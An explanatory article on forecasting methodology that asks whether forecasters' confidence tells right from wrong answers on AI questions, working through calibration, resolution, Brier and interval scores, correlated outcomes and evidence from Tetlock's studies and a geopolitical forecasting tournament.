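# Does forecaster confidence discriminate right from wrong on questions about AI?

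## What does it mean for confidence to tell right from wrong?

People who forecast the progress and risks of artificial intelligence (AI) usually express some degree of certainty. They give a probability or a range of dates, or simply assert that something will happen. Listeners tend to take this certainty as a sign of knowledge. Researchers can test whether it is one by checking whether more certain forecasts turn out right more often than hesitant ones. This test is easy to confuse with a more familiar one, which checks whether a forecaster's probabilities match the frequencies of events on average.

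Two hypothetical forecasters, Iris and Joel, answer the same ten yes-or-no questions about AI. Four of the ten events happen. Iris gives every event a 40% chance. Joel gives five events an 80% chance, and four of them happen. He gives the other five a 0% chance, and none of them happen.

Both forecasters gave probabilities that matched how often the events happened. Exactly 40% of the events to which Iris gave 40% happened. Exactly 80% of the events to which Joel gave 80% happened, and none of the events he ruled out did. But Joel's forecasts would be more useful to someone deciding which of the ten events to prepare for, because they narrow the list to five, while Iris's give only the overall rate.

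Foster and Hart make the same point about rain in *Calibeating* (2022). If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is as well calibrated as one who alternates between 100% and 0% and is right each time. They also cite an older theorem by Foster and Vohra, which shows that a forecaster can guarantee that forecasts match the long-run frequencies, whatever the weather. So matching those frequencies does not prove that the forecaster knows anything about rain.

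### The terms

A *probability forecast* is a forecaster's estimate, from 0% to 100%, of how likely an event is. For a yes-or-no question, confidence is the distance between that estimate and 50%. A low probability can therefore express high confidence, and Joel's 0% answers were the most confident ones he gave. Distance from 50% measures how sure forecasters are of the outcome, but not how much work went into the estimate. Someone could study a coin for a year and be very sure that the right answer is 50%, and their confidence by this measure would still be zero.

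Many AI questions ask for a date or a quantity instead. A forecaster can express confidence on these questions with a *credible interval*, a range that they believe contains the true value with a stated probability, such as 80%. A narrower range means more confidence if the stated probability is the same. The probabilities must match because a forecaster's 50% range is narrower than their 90% range even when they are equally sure of both forecasts. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that began in 2025, collects ranges indirectly. Panelists give the values that they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The range from the lowest to the highest of these values is a 50% credible interval.

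*Calibration* means that events a forecaster gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. For ranges, it means that about 80% of the forecaster's 80% intervals contain the outcome.

*Resolution* is the part of a forecasting score that rewards a forecaster for giving different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not. Joel's forecasts have high resolution, while Iris's have none. Resolution is independent of calibration, and poor calibration is easier for someone else to correct. Suppose Joel had answered 95% where he said 80%, and 10% where he said 0%. His calibration would be poor, but a reader with a long enough record of his answers could convert 95% back to 80% and 10% back to 0% without losing any information. This would not help Iris, because a rule that changes 40% to another number changes it for all ten questions alike.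 The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert make the general point that statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration but cannot improve resolution.

*Confidence discrimination* is the extent to which a forecaster's more confident judgments are right more often than the less confident ones. For probability forecasts, anything above 50% counts as a "yes" and anything below as a "no". Joel was right on four of his five 80% answers and on all five of his 0% answers, which were more confident, so his confidence discriminates. Iris leaned towards "no" ten times and was right six times. She was equally confident each time, so her confidence doesn't distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones.

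A forecaster can have good resolution even if his confidence doesn't separate his right forecasts from his wrong ones. Suppose Joel answers ten new questions, giving five events an 80% chance and the other five a 20% chance. Four of the events at 80% happen, and one of the events at 20% does. His forecasts are useful and his resolution is good, because his probabilities separate what happens from what doesn't. But he is equally confident in every forecast (30 points from 50%) and is right four times in five in both groups, so his level of confidence doesn't help identify which forecasts to distrust.

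Ranges need a slightly different test. If a forecaster's 80% intervals are well calibrated at every width, narrow and wide ones contain the outcome equally often, but the best guess should be closer to the outcome when the interval is narrow.

Sources in this field use the same terms in different senses. On forecasting platforms, "resolution" usually means the settling of a question, and "resolution criteria" are the rules for deciding whether the event happened. In psychology, *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It* (Bornstein and Zickafoose, 1999) defines "resolution" as the correlation between a person's confidence and the correctness of each answer, which is close to what confidence discrimination means here. Meteorologists use "reliability" to mean calibration, while *How to measure metacognition*, a guide to research on how well people judge their own knowledge, lists it as a synonym for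 discrimination. From here on, "resolution" has only its scoring sense, and a question with a known outcome is a *settled question*.

### Three comparisons

"Are confident forecasts more accurate?" is several questions, and people often answer one with evidence about another. In eyewitness research, Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) pointed out in *Eyewitness Accuracy and Confidence* that earlier studies had compared confident witnesses with hesitant ones, but not one witness's confident statements with the same witness's hesitant ones. A police officer may need to decide which witness to believe, or which of a witness's statements. Forecasts allow a third comparison, because people often combine several forecasts into one.

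Confidence can be compared across **one forecaster's answers to many questions**. If confidence discriminates, a reader can rely more on the answers the forecaster gave at 95% than on those given at 60%.

This comparison partly measures skill at recognising easy questions. The superforecaster Dan Mayland gives an example in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Mayland answered 2%, 40% and 80%. The 2% was by far his most confident answer, and it had little to do with AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prize, waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution, so a solution would have had to appear almost at once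 to count by 2027. Reading the rules closely is a real skill, but a high score for it is only weak evidence that a forecaster knows how fast AI will advance.

When **several forecasters answer one question**, the most confident one isn't necessarily the most likely to be right, because people use the probability scale differently. Suppose Nora says 60% when she is unsure and 75% when she is sure, and is right 60% and 75% of the time respectively. Tom says 90% when he is unsure and 99% when he is sure, and is right 60% and 80% of the time. Each of them is right more often when more confident. But if Nora puts 75% on "yes" and Tom puts 90% on "no" for the same question, Nora is more likely to be right, because she is sure and Tom is not.

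The reverse can happen too. If the well-informed members of a group say 90% to everything and the badly informed say 60%, no member's confidence varies, so it cannot separate that member's right answers from wrong ones. But it is an excellent guide to which members are more likely to be right. In either case, finding out whether more confident people tend to be right takes many questions answered by the same people. A single settled question is almost no evidence, because everyone on the correct side is right together.

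**Agreement within a crowd.** A *crowd forecast* combines many people's forecasts into one, usually by taking the median (the middle answer) or a weighted average. Its distance from 50% looks like confidence, but it may not match the confidence of anyone in the crowd. An average of 50% can come from a hundred people who each say 50%, or from fifty who say 5% and fifty who say 95%. In the second case, everyone is confident and half of them are badly wrong. For this reason, Murphy and colleagues report each panelist's own uncertainty separately from the disagreement between panelists.

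Agreement among forecasters is most informative when they reached it independently. If a hundred people say 90% because they all read the same interview, their agreement provides roughly as much evidence as one person's forecast. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, and can therefore make the same mistakes. A firm consensus may still be a sign that the crowd is right, but we would have to check that against crowd forecasts on other settled questions. Neither Nora's record nor Joel's can replace that check.

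### Who forecasts AI, and how they state certainty

The people whose forecasts appear in public debate fall into five rough groups, with some overlap.

*Platform crowds* are the members of websites such as Metaculus, where people post forecasts and the site scores them, and Manifold, where people trade on outcomes and the market price serves as a probability. Most readers see only the combined figure, which is precise and changes from day to day but doesn't show how sure individual members are.

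*Superforecasters* are generalists with a record of accurate short-run forecasts in past tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and collaborators gave the name to the most accurate 2% of participants each year in a competition sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of that work, has since added strong performers from its own public tournament. Organisers choose *domain experts* for their knowledge of the subject. On LEAP they include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The two groups' certainty is unusually easy to compare because both answer in probabilities and percentiles, often with a written explanation, and projects such as LEAP and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT) put the same questions to both.

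*Surveyed researchers* are experts too, but they typically fill in one questionnaire and never receive a score. The form of the questionnaire limits what they can express. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* had respondents choose a probability from a menu that started at 0% and rose in steps of 1%. Those steps are small enough for an event with an even chance, but a respondent who thought an outcome had a one-in-a-thousand chance would have had to either call it impossible or overstate its probability tenfold. Other surveys ask for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of having happened, and that year alone doesn't show how confident the respondent is. Any best guess given without a range has the same problem. Mayland's median forecast for the share of US ride-hailing trips that driverless vehicles would provide in 2030 was 17.3%, and the decimal place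 is no evidence that his range was narrow.

*Company leaders* mostly express their confidence in words rather than numbers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". Sarma and colleagues recount that he repeated the timeline at Davos in January 2026, predicting models at the level of a Nobel laureate in several fields within one to two years. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. Both men sound confident, but "could" is compatible with a probability of 10% or of 70%, and "if not a decade" gives no range to check. Statements like these are the hardest forecasts about AI to score, and they are probably also the most widely heard.

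### Choosing between two confident people

If a reader has to plan around one of two such people, who are equally emphatic but disagree, it helps to check first whether they are predicting the same thing. Sarma and colleagues describe a researcher who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045. AGI is roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can. Both forecasts can be right, because a technology may exist for years before it changes the labour market.

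If the disagreement is real, credentials may not settle it. AI researchers know the subject but usually haven't trained as forecasters, while superforecasters have forecasting skill but usually lack expertise in AI. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each kind of expertise on AGI. Without a way to decide by credentials, most listeners rely on the speaker's tone.

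Calibration does not settle it either. Iris and Joel are both perfectly calibrated, so on the five questions where Iris said 40% and Joel said 80%, their calibration gives no reason to prefer one answer over the other. Four of those five came true, so averaging the two forecasts to 60% would be a mistake. Iris's 40% added no information to Joel's 80% and should not have moved the reader.

Mayland faced this kind of choice on the Millennium Prize question. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said early in 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that how seriously to take that remark was the biggest influence on his forecast, and guessed that other panelists had given it less weight or had never seen it. A tally of how often Hassabis's past predictions came true would have helped somewhat.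 Sorting them by how firmly he made them would have helped more, because Mayland needed to know whether Hassabis's firm predictions come true more often than his tentative ones.

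## How are calibration and resolution measured?

Most measures of forecasting skill start from the *Brier score*, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. On a yes-or-no question, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared gap between the forecaster's probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave for question i, yᵢ is the outcome (1 or 0), and Σ means "add up over all the questions". Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes.

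*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) applied the original version of the score to rain forecasts. That version adds the squared gap for "rain" to the squared gap for "no rain", so scores are twice as large and run from 0 to 2. Some tournaments still use it, so a published score of 0.3 may be respectable or worse than saying 50% every time, depending on the version.

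Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 40% chance. Their expected score, where lower is better, is 0.24 if they report 40%, 0.25 if they report 50%, and 0.40 if they report 0%, so they do best by reporting their actual belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule with this property "strictly proper". The unsquared gap is not proper, because the same person could expect 0.48 from reporting 40% and only 0.40 from reporting 0%, and would do better by pretending to be certain.

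### Splitting the score in three

A poor Brier score can mean that a forecaster knows little, or that they know a good deal and express it in the wrong numbers. The meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate the two in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). His method sorts the questions into groups, so that each group contains the questions to which the forecaster gave the same probability. Then

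Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

where

reliability = (1/N) × Σ nₖ (pₖ − oₖ)²

resolution = (1/N) × Σ nₖ (oₖ − o)²

uncertainty = o × (1 − o)

In these formulas, pₖ is the probability the forecaster gave to each question in group k, nₖ is the number of questions in the group, and oₖ is the share of those questions where the event happened. The o without a subscript is the same share across all N questions, and Σ now sums over the groups.

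The reliability term measures error. It grows as stated probabilities drift away from observed frequencies, and it is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Resolution is larger when events happened much more often in some groups than in others. It is subtracted because it improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. It peaks at 0.25 when half the events happen, and it equals the score of someone who always forecasts the overall frequency.

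Iris and Joel answered ten questions about AI, and four of the events happened. Two more hypothetical forecasters, Clara and Dev, answer the same questions. Clara sorts the events into the same two groups as Joel, but says 60% where he said 80% and 40% where he said 0%. Dev gives every event a 5% chance.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Reliability error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
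| Iris | 40% to all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Joel | 80% to five (four happen), 0% to five (none happen) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Clara | 60% and 40% to the same two groups | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Dev | 5% to all ten | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.3625 |

Clara's row shows how the terms work. Of the events she put at 60%, 80% happened, a gap of 0.2. Of those she put at 40%, none happened, a gap of 0.4. The squares are 0.04 and 0.16, and since the groups are the same size, her reliability error is their average, 0.10. The frequencies in her two groups (80% and 0%) are each 0.4 away from the overall 40%, so her resolution is 0.4 squared, or 0.16. She gets the same resolution as Joel because her stated probabilities don't appear in the resolution formula.

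Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that reliability and resolution are both differences between Brier scores. Replacing each of Clara's probabilities with the observed frequency in its group changes 60% to 80% and 40% to 0%, which lowers her score from 0.18 to 0.08. This 0.10 drop is her reliability error. Her resolution is 0.16, the difference between 0.08 and the 0.24 that a constant base-rate forecast would score.

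The same relabelling changes Dev's 5% to 40% and improves his score from 0.3625 to 0.24, but that only makes him another Iris. (This assumes that we already know the right labels. Working them out from past questions and applying them to new ones is harder.)

Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, cites years of research on weather forecasting by Frederick Sanders, who found that forecasts four days ahead were worse than forecasts one day ahead mainly because their resolution was lower. Calibration declined much less. Forecasters looking further ahead can stay calibrated by moving their forecasts towards the base rate, but this doesn't restore the lost information.

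### Other measures of how well forecasts separate events

A practical weakness of Murphy's method is that it needs forecasts to be grouped. If Iris had arbitrarily answered 40.1%, 40.2%, 40.3% and so on, every question would be its own group, and every group's frequency would be 0% or 100%. Her resolution would jump from 0 to 0.24, the highest possible value. Her reliability error would rise by about the same amount, so her Brier score would barely change.

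Researchers avoid this by rounding forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, but the results then depend on the bins they choose. Even with sensible bins, a small sample makes forecasters look better than they are. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* shows that the usual calculation overestimates how good the score could be after recalibration.

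Yates offered a split that needs no groups:

Brier score = variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts + (mean forecast − o)² − 2 × covariance

The variance of the outcomes equals Murphy's uncertainty. The squared term measures bias, meaning whether the forecaster's probabilities are too high or too low on average. The covariance measures how much higher the forecasts were for events that happened than for events that didn't, and Yates considered it "the heart of forecasting skill". Joel's average forecast was 80% for the events that happened and 13% for the rest, which gives a covariance of 0.16. Clara's averages were 60% and 43%, which gives a covariance of 0.04.

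Clara's covariance is a quarter of Joel's, even though she sorted the events in the same way, because covariance also depends on how far apart the forecasts are. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, separates the two effects by rewriting the score as a mismatch in spread between forecasts and outcomes, a shortfall in correlation, and a bias. Joel's and Clara's forecasts have the same correlation with the outcomes, 0.82. About 0.15 of Clara's score of 0.18 comes from the mismatch in spread, because her forecasts vary too little.

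A third measure, the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC), uses only the order of the forecasts. (ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a plot of hits against false alarms.) *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) explains AUC in terms of pairs, each made up of one event that happened and one that didn't. AUC is the share of pairs in which the forecaster gave the higher probability to the event that happened, with ties counting as half. The ten questions yield 24 such pairs. Joel gets 20 of them right and ties on four, so his AUC is 22/24, or 0.92. Clara's is the same. Iris and Dev tie on every pair and get 0.5, which is also what guessing would produce on average.

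AUC has one clear advantage over Murphy's resolution, which ignores whether events happen more or less often as their forecast probability rises. Yates imagines a market analyst whose stocks always rise when he gives them a 20% chance of rising and never rise when he gives them a 70% chance. His resolution is perfect, and an investor who noticed the pattern could profit by doing the opposite of what he suggests. His AUC is 0, which shows that he gives higher probabilities to the stocks that don't rise.

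### Scoring right answers instead of events

None of the figures so far measures confidence discrimination. Clara has high resolution and favored the correct answer on nine questions out of ten, but she was 60% sure every time, so her confidence doesn't distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones.

Murphy's formula can measure whether confidence discriminates right answers from wrong ones if we redefine the "event" as the chosen answer being correct. Yates describes how psychologists score general-knowledge questions this way, such as whether the Suez Canal is longer than the Panama Canal. People choose an answer and say how sure they are, from 50% to 100%.

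Scored this way, Joel was 80% sure five times and right four times, and 100% sure five times and right every time. He was right 90% of the time overall, so uncertainty is now 0.09. His resolution drops from 0.16 to 0.01 because it now measures whether he was surer when he was right. Clara's resolution is 0. Both keep the same Brier scores because no forecast has changed.

A published resolution figure means little unless we know how the researchers labelled the answers. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) addresses this problem in the intelligence-agency competition that produced the first superforecasters. Unlike rain forecasts, which all concern the same event, the competition's questions ranged from elections to disease counts, so "yes" had no common meaning across them. Merkle and Hartman repeat the calculation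 under many possible labellings and average the results. Sets of AI questions are usually just as mixed, and the same question can be labelled either way. For example, "yes" to "Will the company release its model by June?" means the same as "no" to "Will the company miss its June deadline?"

AUC can also be used to compare right answers with wrong ones. It is then the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Joel has nine right answers and one wrong one. He was more confident in five of the right answers than in the wrong one, and equally confident in the other four, so his AUC is (5 + 2)/9, or 0.78. Clara's is 0.5.

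Many studies report the correlation between confidence and correctness instead. Joel's is only 0.33, even though that is the highest possible for someone who splits ten answers evenly between two levels of confidence and gets one wrong. His mistake was on one of his less confident answers. If it had been on one of his more confident answers, the correlation would have been −0.33. A correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many mistakes there were. Clara's correlation is undefined because her confidence never varies, so the formula would divide by zero.

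Some researchers correlate confidence with the Brier score, which can be misleading. Yates asked 38 students and academics to forecast 20 college basketball games and to rate their knowledge of the teams in each game as good, fair or poor. When people felt they knew little, their forecasts stayed close to 50%. But the correlation between their ratings and their Brier scores was almost zero (−0.007), and Yates concluded that self-judged knowledge was unlikely to predict accuracy.

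That may be right, but we can't establish it from the Brier score alone. Suppose someone says 50% when they feel ignorant and 90% when they feel informed, and is right 70% of the time when they say 90%. They are badly overconfident, and their average Brier score is 0.25 on both sets of answers. The correlation between their confidence and their Brier score would be zero, even though their confident answers are right far more often than a coin flip. We also need the share of right answers at each level of confidence to tell whether confidence discriminates.

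### Scoring ranges

Coverage, the share of a forecaster's ranges that contain the outcome, is an obvious check on those ranges but is easy to game. Anyone can get 80% coverage from ten ranges by making eight extremely wide and two extremely narrow.

Coverage can also mislead when forecasters aren't trying to game it. Suppose a forecaster gives ten 80% ranges, five wide and five narrow, and eight of them contain the outcome. Those eight could be four wide ranges and four narrow ones, or all five wide ranges and only three narrow ones. Total coverage is 80% either way, but in the second case the narrow ranges have 60% coverage, which means the forecaster was overconfident when they felt surest.

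Gneiting and Raftery demonstrate a more extreme version in a simulation. They generated a series in which the next number was sometimes easy and sometimes hard to predict, and compared three methods that each gave 100,000 95% ranges. All three methods had coverage within a tenth of a percentage point of 95%. The first adjusted its ranges to the true difficulty of each prediction, and their average width was 4.00. The second gave the same range every time, with a width of 5.45. The third had the smallest average width, 3.79, but its ranges shrank to a single point when the next number was hardest to predict, so a reader who took narrow ranges as a sign of knowledge would have trusted it on the hardest predictions.

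The *interval score* accounts for this. It adds the width of the range to a penalty when the outcome falls outside it, and again lower is better. The penalty is ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range for an 80% range, and forty times that distance for a 95% range. In the simulation, the method that tracked the true difficulty averaged 9.55, the one with the smallest average width averaged 10.64, and the constant range averaged 16.09.

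A more direct way to test whether confidence discriminates right from wrong is to check whether forecasters' best guesses are closer to the outcome when their ranges are narrower. The widths need a common scale first, because ten points on a benchmark and ten billion dollars of revenue aren't comparable. One option is to divide both the width and the error by the quantity's typical yearly change.

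Two other scores use the forecaster's whole probability distribution. One is the *log score*, on which Metaculus bases its scoring. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened or, for a quantity, of the height of their probability curve at the outcome. Higher scores are better.

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) extends the Brier score to quantities:

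CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

F(x) is the forecaster's probability that the outcome will be x or less. H(x) is 0 for values of x below the actual outcome and 1 for all other values. For a benchmark result, calculating the CRPS amounts to asking "Will it be 50 or less?", "Will it be 51 or less?" and so on for every possible threshold, scoring each answer by the squared gap between F(x) and H(x), and adding up the scores. The CRPS is in the same units as the quantity being forecast. If the forecaster gives a single number instead of a distribution, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome.

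The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the CRPS does. Suppose two forecasters both expect a model to score 60 on a benchmark, and both have bell-shaped distributions, but one gives an 80% range of 53.6 to 66.4 and the other a range of 40.8 to 79.2. If the model scores 62, the narrow forecast does better by about 1.0 on the log score and by 2.1 on the CRPS. If the model scores 85, the narrow forecast does worse by 10.0 on the log score and by 5.0 on the CRPS. So one bad miss cancels out about ten good calls under the log score but only two or three under the CRPS. If a forecaster gives a yes-or-no event a 0% chance and it happens, their log score is infinitely bad, however good their other forecasts were. Yates preferred the Brier score for this reason. Someone who cares mostly about rare catastrophes might reasonably prefer the log score, because the difference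 between 0% and 1% can matter a great deal to them.

An improper score can reward overconfidence. Gneiting and Raftery took about 16,000 sets of computer forecasts of air pressure and asked how much wider or narrower the forecast distributions should have been. The CRPS was best when the distributions were 1.62 times as wide, and the log score when they were 2.41 times as wide, so by both measures the original forecasts were overconfident. An improper score, which uses the height of the forecast curve at the observed pressure without taking its logarithm, was best when they were one-twentieth as wide.

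Murphy's three-way split also applies to forecasts given as ranges. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) divides the CRPS into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. When a survey such as LEAP collects three percentiles rather than a whole distribution, researchers can score each percentile separately with a proper scoring rule.

### Why AI questions supply so little evidence

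All of these measures need many settled questions, and Yates asked in 1982 how many would be enough. Someone who is right 80% of the time has about one chance in nine of getting ten out of ten questions right, so a perfect record on ten confident answers does little to show whether that person should be 80% or 99% sure.

This problem is worse for questions about AI because their outcomes share causes. One technical advance can push scores on a dozen benchmarks past the forecast thresholds in the same quarter, and a chip shortage can hold them all back. A forecaster who expected fast progress will then be right or wrong on all of those questions at once.

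A standard formula from survey sampling shows how much this costs. If n outcomes each have variance v, and any two of them have correlation r, the variance of their average is (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). With independent outcomes it would be v/n. So the n correlated questions are worth only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 40 questions and an average correlation of 0.2, that is 40/8.8, or about 4.5. If a forecaster got 80% of those 40 questions right, the standard error of that figure would be 6 percentage points with independent questions, and it is 19 points with correlated ones.

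Writing more questions of the same kind barely helps. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.2 even a thousand questions count as fewer than five independent ones. Spreading the questions over several years and over topics that don't depend on the same few companies would help more, because it would lower r.

The formula is only a rough guide. Nobody knows the true correlation for AI questions, and it is hard to estimate from a short record. The relevant correlation is also the one between the forecaster's successes, which may be stronger or weaker than the correlation between the events. If a surprise affects confident and hesitant answers equally, it partly cancels out when we compare the two. But confident answers about AI often predict the same kind of outcome. If someone's most confident forecasts all say that dramatic events won't happen this year, one surprising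 year can make all of them wrong, while the hesitant ones remain a mix of right and wrong.

### Low base rates and confident "no" answers

In 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reports that 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts were correct. The geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone could have got 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time, because there were only 51 tornadoes.

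Finley did have skill, though. A tornado appeared 28% of the time when he forecast one and less than 1% of the time when he forecast none. Always forecasting "no" doesn't distinguish between these cases at all, yet it produced a higher share of correct forecasts than Finley's method.

Many questions about AI ask whether something striking will happen by a date in the near future, and most of the time it doesn't. A forecaster can therefore score well by giving every question the same low probability, without being able to tell one question from another. Dev answered 5% on all ten questions and got a poor score of 0.3625 because four of the events happened. If none had happened, the same answers would have scored 0.0025, and Joel, with his five forecasts of 80%, would have scored 0.32.

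Comparing Brier scores across different sets of questions is risky because the score depends partly on how common the outcome is. Yates gives the example of two doctors with scores of 0.13 and 0.23, where lower is better. Only 10% of the first doctor's patients had the disease, so giving every patient a 10% chance would have scored 0.09, which is better than the doctor did. Of the second doctor's patients, 45% had the disease, so giving every patient a 45% chance would have scored 0.2475, which is worse than the doctor did.

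Low base rates can also allow forecasters who know almost nothing about AI to show confidence discrimination. A forecaster might give a 5% probability to each of ten dramatic events and 60% to each of ten close calls. If one of the dramatic events and six of the close calls happen, the confident answers are right nine times in ten and the hesitant ones six times in ten. The forecaster's confidence seems to separate right answers from wrong ones well, but anyone who had noticed that dramatic events are rare could have done the same. We can test whether confidence reflects more than this by looking at each kind of question separately, or by comparing several forecasters who answered the same questions.

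The usual correction is a *skill score*, which for the Brier score is 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by that of a simple reference forecast. With the base rate as the reference, Joel gets 0.67, Clara 0.25, Iris 0 and Dev −0.51. The choice of reference matters a great deal when the quantity being forecast has a trend. Siegert examined forecasts of European summer temperatures, which had been rising. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees compared with the long-run average, but only 0.043 degrees compared with a simple model that predicted each summer from the one before. Almost half of their apparent skill had therefore come from the warming trend. Many measures of AI progress have risen much more steeply than European temperatures, so a fair reference for questions about them is a forecast that recent trends will continue.

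## How well does confidence track accuracy outside AI?

Researchers usually treat weather forecasters as the model of well-placed confidence. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1977 study by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, which found that forecasters predicting next-day rain were very well calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.13. A well-calibrated forecaster is right more often on the days when she is surer.

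Forecasting tomorrow's rain has advantages that most forecasting lacks. The forecaster finds out within a day whether she was right, and the physics of the atmosphere stays the same, so last year's lessons still apply. She also answers the same question hundreds of times a year, so she can learn how often her 70% forecasts come true. A question such as whether Greece will leave the euro doesn't allow that kind of practice. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, cite earlier studies that found good calibration among expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, who also got clear, repeated feedback.

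### Political experts

The best-known evidence against experts' confidence comes from Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which reports on a project that ran for almost 20 years. According to Collins's summary of the book, *Expert Political judgment*, experts rated three possible outcomes of a political or economic event from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. The outcomes might be, for example, that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.

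Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts. According to a review of his later book, *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened, and roughly a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen.

These figures show that the experts were poorly calibrated, but their confidence was still informative. A reader who knew this record could have treated "certain" as a 75% chance and "impossible" as a 15% chance.

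Estimates of the experts' overconfidence differ widely. Macmillan Learning, a textbook publisher, says experts were 80% confident on average in more than 27,000 predictions but were right less than 40% of the time. Moore and colleagues put the experts' average overconfidence at 12 percentage points. Both estimates probably concern the same answers, because 82,361 divided by three outcomes is about 27,450. The 12-point figure seems safer because Tetlock was one of Moore's coauthors.

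Overconfidence varied widely around that average. Experts making long-term forecasts in their own field were overconfident by more than 20 points, while those making short-term forecasts outside their field were overconfident by about 3. Because the two groups differed in both time horizon and expertise, this comparison can't show which contributed more to the overconfidence. But Tetlock also found that people forecasting outside their field were no less accurate than the specialists, which suggests that the specialists' knowledge raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

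Tetlock's most famous finding, as Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) recounts, is that "foxes," who combined many smaller ideas, forecast better than "hedgehogs," who explained events with a single grand theory. Foxes had better calibration and better discrimination, Tetlock's term for what Murphy called resolution. Hedgehogs gave more extreme probabilities, so a listener who picked the surer of two experts would have tended to pick the worse forecaster, even though the events each expert called "certain" were likelier than those they called "impossible."

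Experts do know something, and in the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, Tetlock objected to people who used the book to justify ignoring expert opinion on Brexit. The experts in the study also worked under poor conditions for learning. According to Moore and colleagues, they lacked rewards for accuracy, training in probability, practice, and prompt, unambiguous feedback.

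### The geopolitical tournament

The competition that produced the first superforecasters provided most of these things. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 settled questions over three years. Forecasters received Brier scores and could see their rank on a leaderboard. The organisers also left out questions whose answers seemed more than 90% certain, so nobody could build a good record just by predicting that very unlikely events wouldn't happen.

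Moore and colleagues tested confidence discrimination directly by checking whether the outcome each forecaster rated most likely came true. On average, forecasters were 65.4% sure and were right 63.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose with confidence almost point for point over most of the scale, and forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time.

The pattern broke down at 100% confidence. Forecasters expressed complete certainty in 7.8% of their forecasts, but only 84% of those came true, a smaller share than at 95% confidence. About 6,000 of the forecasts made with complete certainty were wrong. Mellers and colleagues, who studied the first two years of the tournament, found that forecasts of 100% were right about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the time a question was open, and about 90% of the time when made in the last fifth. They attributed this to a lack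 of updating.

Part of the link between confidence and accuracy comes from the timing and format of the questions rather than from insight into politics. Forecasters became surer and more accurate as a question's deadline approached, since fewer things could still happen. Some questions also had as many as five possible answers, and people are less sure and less often right when choosing among five answers than between two. A reader comparing a January forecast with a June one would therefore learn less from the difference in confidence than the pooled figures suggest.

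Asking forecasters how much they knew was far less useful than asking them for probabilities. They rated their own expertise on each question from 1 to 5, and these ratings had no strong relationship with accuracy or calibration. In the second year, they rated themselves relative to the others answering the same question. Accurate ratings would have averaged 3, but the actual average was 2.44, so forecasters tended to underrate themselves. Moore and colleagues suggest that people can tell when they know more about a question than they did last month, but find it hard to judge whether they know more than someone else.

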